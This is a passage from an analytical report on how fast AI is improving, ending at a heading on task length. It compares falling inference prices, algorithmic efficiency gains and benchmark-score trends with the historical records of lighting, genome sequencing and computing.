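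AI chips have an ordinary or slightly high learning rate when measured the same way as solar panels, and rapid sales growth accounts for much of their yearly improvement. If chip output grew by only 40% a year, as solar's did for decades, a learning rate of 20 to 26% would improve performance per dollar by 1.12x to 1.16x a year, close to the 1.14x for solar panels.

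## How fast the price of a fixed AI capability falls

Running an AI model costs less each year, partly because chips get cheaper. The price of a fixed capability reflects this and the other causes, such as models needing less computation or companies accepting smaller profits. It is AI's closest equivalent to the price of a lumen-hour of light or the cost of sequencing a genome, which makes it the best single test of whether AI improves faster than earlier technologies. Roodman estimated in September 2026 that this price falls by a factor of 13 each year, but other methods give factors from less than 2 to 50.

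### How researchers measure the price

Researchers choose a benchmark and a score, such as 75% on a science exam. They go through the models in order of release and keep each one that reaches the score at a lower price than any earlier model did. Then they fit a straight line to the logarithm of those prices. The line's downward slope is k, the continuous rate at which the price falls.

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI applied this method to six benchmarks in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). One of them, GPQA Diamond, is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, on which the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33%. OpenAI charged $30 per million tokens of input to GPT-4 and $60 per million tokens of output. Cottier and colleagues gave input three times the weight of output, for an average price of $37.50 per million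 tokens. Five later models reached the same score, each at a lower price than any before it.

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

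The price fell 312-fold in 21 months. Using only the first and last prices, k = ln(312)/1.75 = 3.28, or 27x a year. The published rate is 40x a year because it comes from a line fitted to all six prices, and the lowest price dropped from $6.00 to $0.13 within eleven weeks of early 2024. Both methods are reasonable, but the published rate is about 50% higher.

The capability in this example is also modest. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. On the other hand, the calculation ignores the gain in quality. Phi 4 scored 53%, so buyers at the end of 2024 got a much better model as well as a lower price.

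### Estimates of the rate

Cottier and colleagues fitted price trends for 21 combinations of benchmark and score. The price fell by between 9x and 900x a year, with a median of 50x. When they used only prices from after January 2024, the median rose to 200x.

The study's fastest price decline, about 900x a year, is extrapolated from seven months of data on four models, and no price in the study actually fell 900-fold. Over that period, the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell 62-fold, from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to $0.12 in December. The largest fall in the data took almost three years. The price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from $60 in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024, or 10.5x a year.

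Epoch AI has since favored lower figures. Its article *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall in price "very roughly" at 5x to 10x a year. The article describes the 2025 study as less than ideal evidence, partly because it left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT had reached the same range in *The Price of Progress*, using prices from April 2024 to late 2025. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by its price per token, and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Cottier and colleagues. Among the models with the best combinations of score and price, the cost of a given score fell 5.3x a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7x on a mock version of the AIME (an American mathematics contest), and 4.7x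 on SWE-bench Verified (which tests whether models can fix real software). The SWE-bench figure comes from only 13 prices, and its 90% confidence interval extends from 0.7x, a price rise, to 32x.

The 13x estimate in Roodman's report covers 2023 to 2026 and five benchmarks. It too counts the full cost of answering a question. A model usually scores higher when it reasons for longer, so Epoch drew a curve of cost against score for each model. Laying the curves over one another shows the cheapest way to reach any score at a given date, as Huxiu's *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026) explains. Roodman and Bye give rates of 16x to 19x a year for mathematics and 7x to 10x for games such as chess.

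CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (August 2026) gives a faster estimate. It uses costs per task measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds that the cost of a given level of capability fell by a factor of about 30 in a year. One year is a short basis for a trend, however, and the 13x estimate uses about three years of data.

### Hardware, competition and algorithms

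Gundlach and colleagues also studied why the price falls by comparing price trends for all models with those for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. If so, the fall in open-weight prices measures technical progress, and any extra fall among all models comes from commercial pressure.

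Prices for open-weight models fell 4.6x a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7x on the mock AIME. Gundlach and colleagues then removed the effect of falling hardware prices, which they took to be 30% a year, or 1.43x. They attribute the remaining decline, about 3.2x a year on GPQA Diamond and 3.3x on the mock AIME, to better algorithms.

| Benchmark | Total fall per year | Competition | Hardware | Algorithms | Algorithms' share of logarithmic fall |
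|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 1.15x | 1.43x | 3.2x | 70% |
| Mock AIME | 11.7x | 2.5x | 1.43x | 3.3x | 48% |

Using Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49x for hardware would barely change the result. The open-weight rates are a larger source of uncertainty. For the mock AIME, the 90% interval runs from 1.9x to 11.3x, which is too wide to show how much of the total comes from competition.

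Gundlach and colleagues support their 3x figure with a separate study, which found that models' energy efficiency on unchanged hardware improved 3.1x from 2023 to 2025. But that is only about 1.8x a year, which suggests that the technology may be improving more slowly than open-weight prices indicate.

*How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that prices at fixed MMLU scores fell much less among open models than among all models. It suggests that cheap open models may have caused the sudden drops around May 2024 by forcing sellers of closed models to charge less. Such drops raise the measured rate of decline for a year or two, but they can't be repeated indefinitely because competition can lower a price only until it reaches the cost of supply.

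### Profit margins and subsidies

Prices can also fall because sellers give up profit or sell at a loss. Cottier and colleagues thought that shrinking margins might explain some of the decline but found no clear evidence that they did. More recent price cuts make this explanation harder to dismiss. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens. The three largest AI developers all lowered prices within weeks of each other.

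Epoch's most striking example also uses Luna. In January 2025, reaching 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004 with Luna, a 725-fold fall. If the Luna figure uses the reduced price, the fivefold price cut accounts for about a quarter of the fall on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI may have found a cheaper way to run Luna or accepted less profit.

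Shrinking margins and subsidies could account for a substantial part of the price decline, but not most of it. Suppose that over three years sellers went from charging four times their running costs to charging half of them. This extreme change would cut prices eightfold, or 2x a year. Running costs would still have to fall 6.5x a year for prices to fall 13x a year.

Prices may also be too low to cover the cost of training the models. This matters less for the comparison with sequencing, because the sequencing figures also exclude the cost of developing new methods.

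### Tuned and distilled models

A benchmark score represents a fixed capability only if a cheap model that matches an expensive one on the test also matches it on other tasks. Developers can train on a benchmark's questions by accident, or choose training material with the benchmark in mind. Cottier and colleagues thought that choosing material this way had become more common since 2024.

Even a small amount of tuning can distort the price. In Gundlach and colleagues' data for GPQA Diamond, a tenfold higher price goes with a gain of 0.57 in the log-odds of a correct answer, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A rise from 70% to 75% is a gain of 0.25. By this relationship, those five points are worth

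10^(0.25/0.57) ≈ 2.8

times the price. A cheap model whose score tuning had raised from 70% to 75% would therefore look 2.8 times cheaper than it should. If this happened once over three years, it would add a factor of only 1.4 to the yearly rate. In a series that lasts a year, it could account for a large part of the fall.

Chatbot Arena offers a partial check on whether models score well by memorising test answers, because its users ask their own questions and vote for the better of two answers. Cottier and colleagues' fitted prices imply that matching GPT-4 in the Arena became about 77x cheaper a year, compared with 40x on GPQA Diamond. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline. However, developers can still tune models to give answers that voters like but that aren't always correct.

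Zhu found the problem to be more serious. The study's price index places models on a common capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. Removing six reference points suspected of contamination barely changed the ranking of models, but it lowered the estimated annual fall in log price by 0.40 to 0.51 under two of the methods tried. The main estimate of that fall is only 0.51. Benchmarks can evidently rank models correctly and still measure the gaps between them poorly.

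Distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, is a real improvement if the small model can do the same work. But Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the measured price fall may not carry over to other uses.

Cheap sequencing had a similar weakness, because it relied on the human genome that earlier projects had assembled at great expense. A distilled model likewise depends on a costly predecessor, and its output may also be less complete.

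### The effect of starting with a new capability

The price of an AI capability falls fastest when the capability is new. Roodman and Bye find that the price of reaching a given score at first falls by 66% a quarter, equivalent to a factor of 75 a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or a factor of 4.7 a year. They suggest that the first company to reach a level of capability can briefly charge a premium before competitors and better technology remove it.

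If k declines steadily between those two rates, the price falls about 38x in the first year and 9x in the second. A study that follows each capability for only its first year would therefore find a rate about four times as high as one that starts a year later. This also explains why the price in the o3 example fell by more than 80x a year, much faster than the 13x average.

Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern across levels of difficulty. The price of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of 1.7. Models had been reaching the lowest scores for longer, and cheap models could already do so, so the price had less room to fall.

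Historical price series seldom begin when a technology is new. People had bought light for thousands of years before 1800, and the figures for computing include long periods between major inventions. The 4.7x rate for a two-year-old capability is a better match for these records than the 75x rate, although two years is still very short compared with the history of lighting.

### Price per token and cost per task

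Companies usually charge by the token, but customers want finished work. The two are related by

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

A lower price per token does not guarantee a cheaper result. In an example from Huxiu, a model's tokens cost a tenth as much, but it uses 30 times as many, so the task costs three times as much.

The cost of a given result can also fall while the price per token rises. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score. Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell about threefold, even though the price per token almost tripled. At that pace, the cost falls 5.2x a year.

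List prices have fallen more slowly than prices at a fixed score because the models on sale have also improved. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median list price fell from about $30 per million input tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or roughly 3.9x a year. This median isn't what a typical buyer pays, because it gives a little-used model the same weight as a popular one and the listed prices range from $0.01 to $150.

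Zhu's index deals with quality more directly. Its main estimate is that the quality-adjusted price per token falls 1.7x a year (k = 0.51), with a 95% interval from 1.1x to 2.4x. The estimate ranges from 1.4x to 2.4x depending on the reference points and how measurement error is treated. If the index follows only the prices of models that stay on sale, the fall is just 1.07x, because developers seldom change the price of an existing model and instead release a better or cheaper one. Such an index misses the gain from new models, just as official indexes missed the arrival of better lamps.

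Zhu's data do not establish that the quality-adjusted price per completed task has fallen. Zhu's and Roodman's results differ at least partly because Zhu tracks the range of models on sale, while Roodman tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score. Prices fall quickly for a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every few months. They fall more slowly for a buyer who keeps choosing from the same part of the market, and that buyer may spend the savings on longer reasoning.

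Running the most capable models has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best-scoring model on their three benchmarks rises 3x to 18x a year. Running SWE-bench Verified on some models now costs thousands of dollars. If the price of computation falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, achieving the top score costs ten times as much as before.

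Customers' bills can therefore rise while the price of a fixed capability falls. IMD, a Swiss business school, reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding tool that cost $500 to $2,000 per user per month. Britain's use of light also grew as the price of light fell. Uber's higher spending would contradict the price data only if its engineers were getting the same work done as before.

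Benchmarks also leave out some of the cost of real work. Mira, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that companies also pay for failed attempts, for checking the results and for a person to approve them. If these costs stay constant while computation gets cheaper, they soon make up most of the total. Suppose a task needs $1 of computation and $1 of human checking. If the price of computation falls by a factor of 13 each year, the computation costs less than a cent after two years, but the task still costs just over a dollar.

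### Comparison with sequencing and computing

| Measure | Period | Yearly multiple | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: cheapest way to reach a score (Roodman) | 2023–2026 | 13x | 2.56 |
| AI: the same, two years after a score is first reached (Roodman and Bye) | Within 2023–2026 | 4.7x | 1.55 |
| AI: best combinations of score and price (*The Price of Progress*) | 2024–2025 | 4.7x to 11.7x | 1.54 to 2.46 |
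| AI: all models at a given score (*The Price of Progress*) | 2024–2025 | 1.6x to 7.0x | 0.47 to 1.94 |
| AI: quality-adjusted price per token (Zhu) | 2025–2026 | 1.7x | 0.51 |
| Sequencing: cost per genome, best two years | 2007–2009 | 10x | 2.30 |
| Sequencing: cost per genome, best five years | 2007–2012 | 4.3x | 1.46 |
| Computing: cost of a calculation, best decade | 1985–1995 | 2.1x | 0.74 |
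| Computing: cost of a calculation, long run | 1945–2006 | 1.6x | 0.47 |

The estimates that withstand these objections show the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score falling by about 5x to 13x a year. Altman's tenfold claim is within that range. The 50x and 900x figures come from short data series that mostly follow new capabilities.

The price of a fixed AI capability has fallen much faster than the price of computing did. Even the low end of the AI range is more than twice the rate of computing's best decade, with both expressed as continuous rates. Some of the AI decline may reflect thinner profit margins or models tuned to benchmarks, but these are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

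The comparison with sequencing is much closer. Gundlach and colleagues' data cover about a year and a half, so the fair match is sequencing's best two years, when its cost fell 10x a year. Their rate is slightly higher than that for the mock AIME and about half as high for GPQA Diamond. Roodman's data cover three years. The cost of sequencing fell 102-fold in its best two years and then about 2.7x a year, which gives roughly 6.5x a year over three years. Roodman's 13x a year is faster, but the extreme change in margins described above would reduce it to 6.5x, the same as sequencing.

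The stronger case for AI is that its prices have fallen rapidly for longer than sequencing prices did. If the coarser evidence since November 2021 is right, the price of AI has fallen about 13x a year for almost five years, compared with 4.3x a year in sequencing's fastest five years. However, the AI average keeps adding new capabilities while their prices are falling fastest, whereas the sequencing series follows one product throughout. After two years, the price of a given AI capability is falling 4.7x a year, barely faster than sequencing's five-year rate.

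The sequencing figures are also average costs at working laboratories, while the highest AI figures are based on the cheapest model available. Across all models, the cost of a given score fell 3.8x a year on GPQA Diamond and 7.0x a year on the mock AIME, and sequencing's fastest five-year decline falls between those rates. For buyers who choose the cheapest model and whose work resembles the benchmark, the price of AI has probably fallen faster than the price of sequencing did in any five-year period. The evidence doesn't yet show that the cost of completing a task with AI in ordinary use has fallen faster than even the cost of computing.

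## How much comes from better algorithms

Developers can improve a model without more or better chips by changing its design, its training procedure or the text it learns from, so that each operation achieves more. Algorithmic efficiency measures this gain as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so it doubles when half the compute gives the same result. *The Price of Progress* inferred gains of about 3x a year from prices, whereas studies of training count the operations directly.

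### Estimates from past models

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt popular image-recognition networks and counted the operations each needed to match the accuracy AlexNet reached in 2012. By 2019 the same accuracy took 44 times less compute, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of 1.7 a year, doubling about every 16 months.

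For language models, Ho and colleagues relied on statistics instead. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. Their measure of performance was the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. Earlier research had found that loss depends on a model's size and its training data roughly as

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the year of publication, as if later researchers had bigger models and more data than they really did. Training compute is roughly 6·N·D, so the growth rates of the two effective values add up to the growth rate of efficiency.

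*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew 2.7x a year (k = 0.99), with a range of 1.8x to 6.4x. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, later gave a much wider interval of 1.5x to 64x, based on updated data, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

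The method assumes that all developers have equally good techniques at any given date. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, objected that some have better algorithms and data than others. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating, because correcting for it could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower. The method also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues tried versions without this assumption, and they fitted the historical data almost equally well, so the data could not show whether the assumption is correct.

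### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the second assumption by training small language models with and without individual improvements and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The actual figure was 7.9.

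Published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, raise the total to about 76x. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a gain of about 22,000x over the same years, 290 times as much.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by varying the size of the training run. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^(−α) for the old design and C^(−β) for the new one, where C is training compute and β is larger than α. To match the new design, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(β/α). The saving is the ratio of the two amounts:

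gain ∝ C^(β/α − 1)

The gain from replacing the LSTM with the transformer grows as training runs get bigger, even without new inventions. Ho reports that in the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

Extending these lines to the typical compute budgets of 2023, about 10²² operations, gives a total gain of 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year. The switch from the LSTM to the early transformer contributes 352x. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, contributes another 3.7x. These two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both save more compute in larger runs. All other improvements together contribute 2.6x in eleven years, or 1.09x a year. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain since 2012 may be only about 20x, or 1.3x a year, which is slower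 than Moore's law.

These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, five orders of magnitude short of the scale the figures describe, so a small error in either slope would change the total greatly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a total of 6,930x from the same study, twice the current figure. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

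### Estimates since 2025

Two later studies also measured slow progress in small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Replacing both the 2019 recipe and text with those from 2025 made training about 15 times as efficient, a gain of 1.57 times a year. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44 times, so here too the gains overlap.

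The other study, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026), examined a public competition to train a copy of GPT-2's smallest version as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. It estimates that competitors have cut the compute needed about 30-fold, or 1.6x a year over the seven years since GPT-2's release. The rules fix the training data, so this rate excludes gains from better data. A rough allowance for those gains raises it to 2.2x a year. The competition began only in 2024, and some of the winning tricks don't work in larger models.

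Studies of recent large models give much higher rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale and estimates about 6x a year. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher tracks the smallest training run that reached each level of a capability index. The median across levels is 16x a year, and Scher gets 60x by weighting some levels more than others.

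With so few models, a single pair can produce an absurd rate of efficiency improvement. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency kept rising fivefold every month, it would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

Distillation also raises these estimates. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute that trained the teacher.

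| Source | Fixed target | Period | Yearly gain | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7x | 0.54 |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 0.99 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 budgets | Loss | 2012–2023 | 2.1x | 0.74 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 10¹⁶ operations | Loss | 2012–2023 | 1.3x | 0.27 |
| Patel and Han | Score on ten easy tests | 2019–2025 | 1.57x | 0.45 |
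| Gundlach, without better data | GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | 1.6x | 0.48 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scale | Recent models | 6x | 1.79 |
| MIRI, median | Capability index | Recent models | 16x | 2.77 |

Ho's best guess is now 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. This is higher than the 2024 estimate partly because it includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. On some benchmarks, reasoning alone improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, although reasoning models cost more to run. Public data on post-training compute are too scarce to show a trend.

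The low estimates come from controlled experiments on models far smaller than those AI companies sell. The high estimates cover the models companies sell, but depend on a few data points, uncertain compute figures and benchmarks that developers can train for. Comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 avoids some of these problems. The two took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on general knowledge, which suggests that algorithmic efficiency grew 2x to 5x a year. For large models, that rate has the best support, and 10x is possible if post-training counts.

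### Effective compute

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the effect of better algorithms as equivalent to having more hardware. To get effective compute, researchers therefore multiply training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows

5 × 3 = 15x a year

The new run should then perform as well as one using the previous year's methods and 15 times that year's compute. In continuous rates, compute contributes 1.61 of the 2.71 total and algorithms contribute 1.10, or about 40%. With Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 2.1x for algorithms, effective compute would grow 10.5x a year, and with Ho's 10x it would grow 50x.

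Such figures measure growth in effective compute, which is an input to training, rather than in what the model can do, though they look faster than anything in the historical records. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the removable part of a transformer's loss fell roughly as C^(−0.093), where C is training compute. Fifteen times as much compute therefore multiplies it by 15^(−0.093), or about 0.78, a reduction of only 22%. That percentage doesn't measure how much more useful the model becomes.

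The multiplication also fails for some kinds of progress. Distillation makes it cheaper to match what a larger model can already do, but it doesn't improve the best model. A developer who uses it to cut the cost of an old capability tenfold has not gained the equivalent of a training run ten times larger.

### Other software

Algorithms outside AI have improved at very different rates. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) examined 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family contains all the methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They compared methods by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, and calculated yearly rates of improvement for 110 families.

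| Problem size n | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The gains grow with problem size for much the same reason that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Replacing a method that takes n steps with one that takes log₂ n steps cuts the number of steps by a factor of 2 when n is 4 and by a factor of 4 when n is 16. The improvement for finding the nearest point in a dataset is 15-fold with 100 points and about 4 million-fold with 100 million.

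Nearly half the algorithm families barely improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year (11x), which is faster than most estimates for AI. In these fast-improving families, the first method typically needed a number of steps that grew exponentially with the size of the problem, and a later method did not. The rates are calculated correctly, but the original method could never have solved a large problem, so nobody's computing costs fell that fast.

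In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) looked instead at practical performance in logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, scheduling and other optimization problems, and machine learning.

In competitions, programs for satisfiability problems became 5 to 15% faster each year. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and roughly half of the gain came from better hardware. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but Grace couldn't tell how much of this came from hardware. Some solvers for mixed integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, doubled in speed every year on the same hardware. Grace warns that people had pointed to these solvers because they had improved so much.

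Overall, Grace found that algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware. If hardware improved at computing's long-run rate of 1.6x a year, algorithms would have improved by roughly 1.3x to 1.6x a year. The estimates for small language models with data held fixed cover the same range, while large models have improved faster.

But even the gains in large models have a precedent. Ho and colleagues cite a review of linear programming, a related kind of optimization, which found that new versions of one commercial solver made it more than 1,000 times as fast between 1988 and 1995. That is at least 2.7x a year, and their own estimate for language models is 2.7x. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made linear programming only nine times as fast, or 1.12x a year.

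AI's algorithms have therefore improved much faster than algorithms for a typical problem, and about as fast as the best solvers did in their best years. The solvers are the fairer comparison because language models are also studied because they succeeded. Only the estimates of 6x a year or more would put AI clearly ahead of the solvers, and those estimates are the least certain.

### Whether efficiency can be separated from spending

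If the largest gains appear only in large training runs, obtaining them requires paying for those runs. The yearly rate of progress also depends on which old algorithm serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of transformers that differ only in size. Each uses a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each token. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises 63% a year as compute budgets grow, although the design never changes. But they are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so progress by that comparison is zero.

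The split of effective compute growth between spending and algorithms therefore depends on which gains count as algorithmic. With compute growing 5x a year and efficiency 2.1x, algorithms account for 31% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. But part of the efficiency gain needed both a new design and larger runs. Counting only the 1.3x available to small runs lowers the algorithms' share to about 11%. These shares are rough because the rates cover different periods, but the choice of what to count affects them more than the mismatched dates do.

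Ho accepts that scale matters but doubts that it explains everything. In the year before the 2026 article, models improved without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain that improvement more easily than scale would. Companies spend billions of dollars on data, including specially written material and practice tasks. Patel and Han caution that carefully selecting text may help small models more than large ones, so their results don't show how much of the progress in the largest models comes from data.

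Larger budgets can also speed up the search for better algorithms. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggested that researchers may always have plenty of decent ideas but need better hardware to test most of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate consistent with this, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took only 10%. Tadepalli estimates that staff at the leading AI companies has grown about 2.4x a year since late 2022. Algorithmic efficiency has grown at a similar rate, 2.5x a year by Tadepalli's weighted average of four studies.

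Research spending doesn't rule out comparing these gains with earlier ones, because makers of lamps and chips also paid for research and the rates for those technologies don't subtract it. A more serious problem is that much of the gain depends on training runs getting larger. A developer who kept training models with 10¹⁶ operations would have received only a small part of the gain that the largest companies did, whereas a household that bought a better lamp got more light from each watt without having to use more electricity every year.

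## Whether benchmark scores and task lengths can be read as rates

Compute and algorithms are inputs to a model, so their growth doesn't measure how much more the model can do. Researchers measure capability with benchmark scores, an index that combines many benchmarks, and the length of the tasks that models complete. Only task length has a yearly multiple that could be compared with a historical record, and that multiple is hard to interpret.

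### Scores on a single test

Tier 4 of FrontierMath contains the benchmark's hardest problems. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated, meaning its problems can no longer distinguish between the best models.

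These two scores, 14 months apart, give three very different yearly rates.

| Quantity | July 2025 | September 2026 | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of problems solved | 5% | 97.6% | 13x rise |
| Share of problems failed | 95% | 2.4% | 23x fall |
| Odds (solved divided by failed) | 0.053 | 41 | 300x rise |

None of them measures how fast AI improved at mathematics. The share of problems solved can rise by only another 2.5%, so its growth must now stop, however fast models improve.

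Taking the logarithm of the odds removes the ceiling. If p is the share of problems solved, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which can rise or fall without limit. On Tier 4 they rose from −2.9 to 3.7. The log-odds increase by one when the share rises from 5% to 13%, from 50% to 73% or from 97.6% to 99.1%.

The transformation treats these three gains as equal progress, which the scores cannot confirm. It also magnifies small differences near 100%. If GPT-6 Astra had scored 98.8%, the odds would have grown about 550x a year instead of 300x.

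Faulty questions also lower the highest score a model can reach. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for the first version of FrontierMath, and Epoch rescales such scores so that the highest attainable one counts as 100%. If Tier 4 had the same error rate, a flawless model would have scored 57% in July 2025, and the 5% score would count as 9% after rescaling. The growth in the odds would then drop to about 180x a year.

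How fast a score rises also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. If all the problems were about equally hard, a small improvement could take a model from solving almost none to solving almost all. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) adds that even a perfect scale for answering mathematics questions would not be a scale of mathematical ability. For example, a pupil who gets six questions out of ten right is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four.

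### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks saturate within a few years, so no single one covers a long period. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links them through models that took several. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the known scores. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

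The highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. Among non-reasoning models it rose by 6 points a year.

A 14-point rise on Epoch's index cannot be converted into a meaningful percentage, because the scores Epoch assigned to its two reference models, 130 and 150, are arbitrary. A rise from 130 to 144 is 10.8%. If Epoch had set the reference scores at 30 and 50, the same progress would be a rise from 30 to 44, or 47%. Lewis notes that an earlier version of the index put GPT-5 at 2.7.

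Converting points into odds doesn't give a single rate either, because the result depends on the benchmark. In Epoch's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but different slopes.

| Gain in a year | Growth in odds on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Growth in odds on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 1.6x | 3.5x |
| 14 points | 3.1x | 19x |

A gain of 14 points is 2.3 times a gain of 6 points wherever the index's zero is set, so the index can show that progress has sped up. However, the comparison is partly between kinds of model, because the 6-point figure is for non-reasoning models, not simply for the years before 2024.

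Even this comparison holds only if a point represents the same gain everywhere on the scale. Lewis argues that the equal steps come from the assumed curve and that the data can't confirm them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, which fitted the scores almost as well. The paper estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the later step less impressive. It suggested that sparse data on the older models might explain the mismatch, but Lewis sees it as a sign that equal numbers of points need not represent equal gains in ability.

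### How METR measures task length

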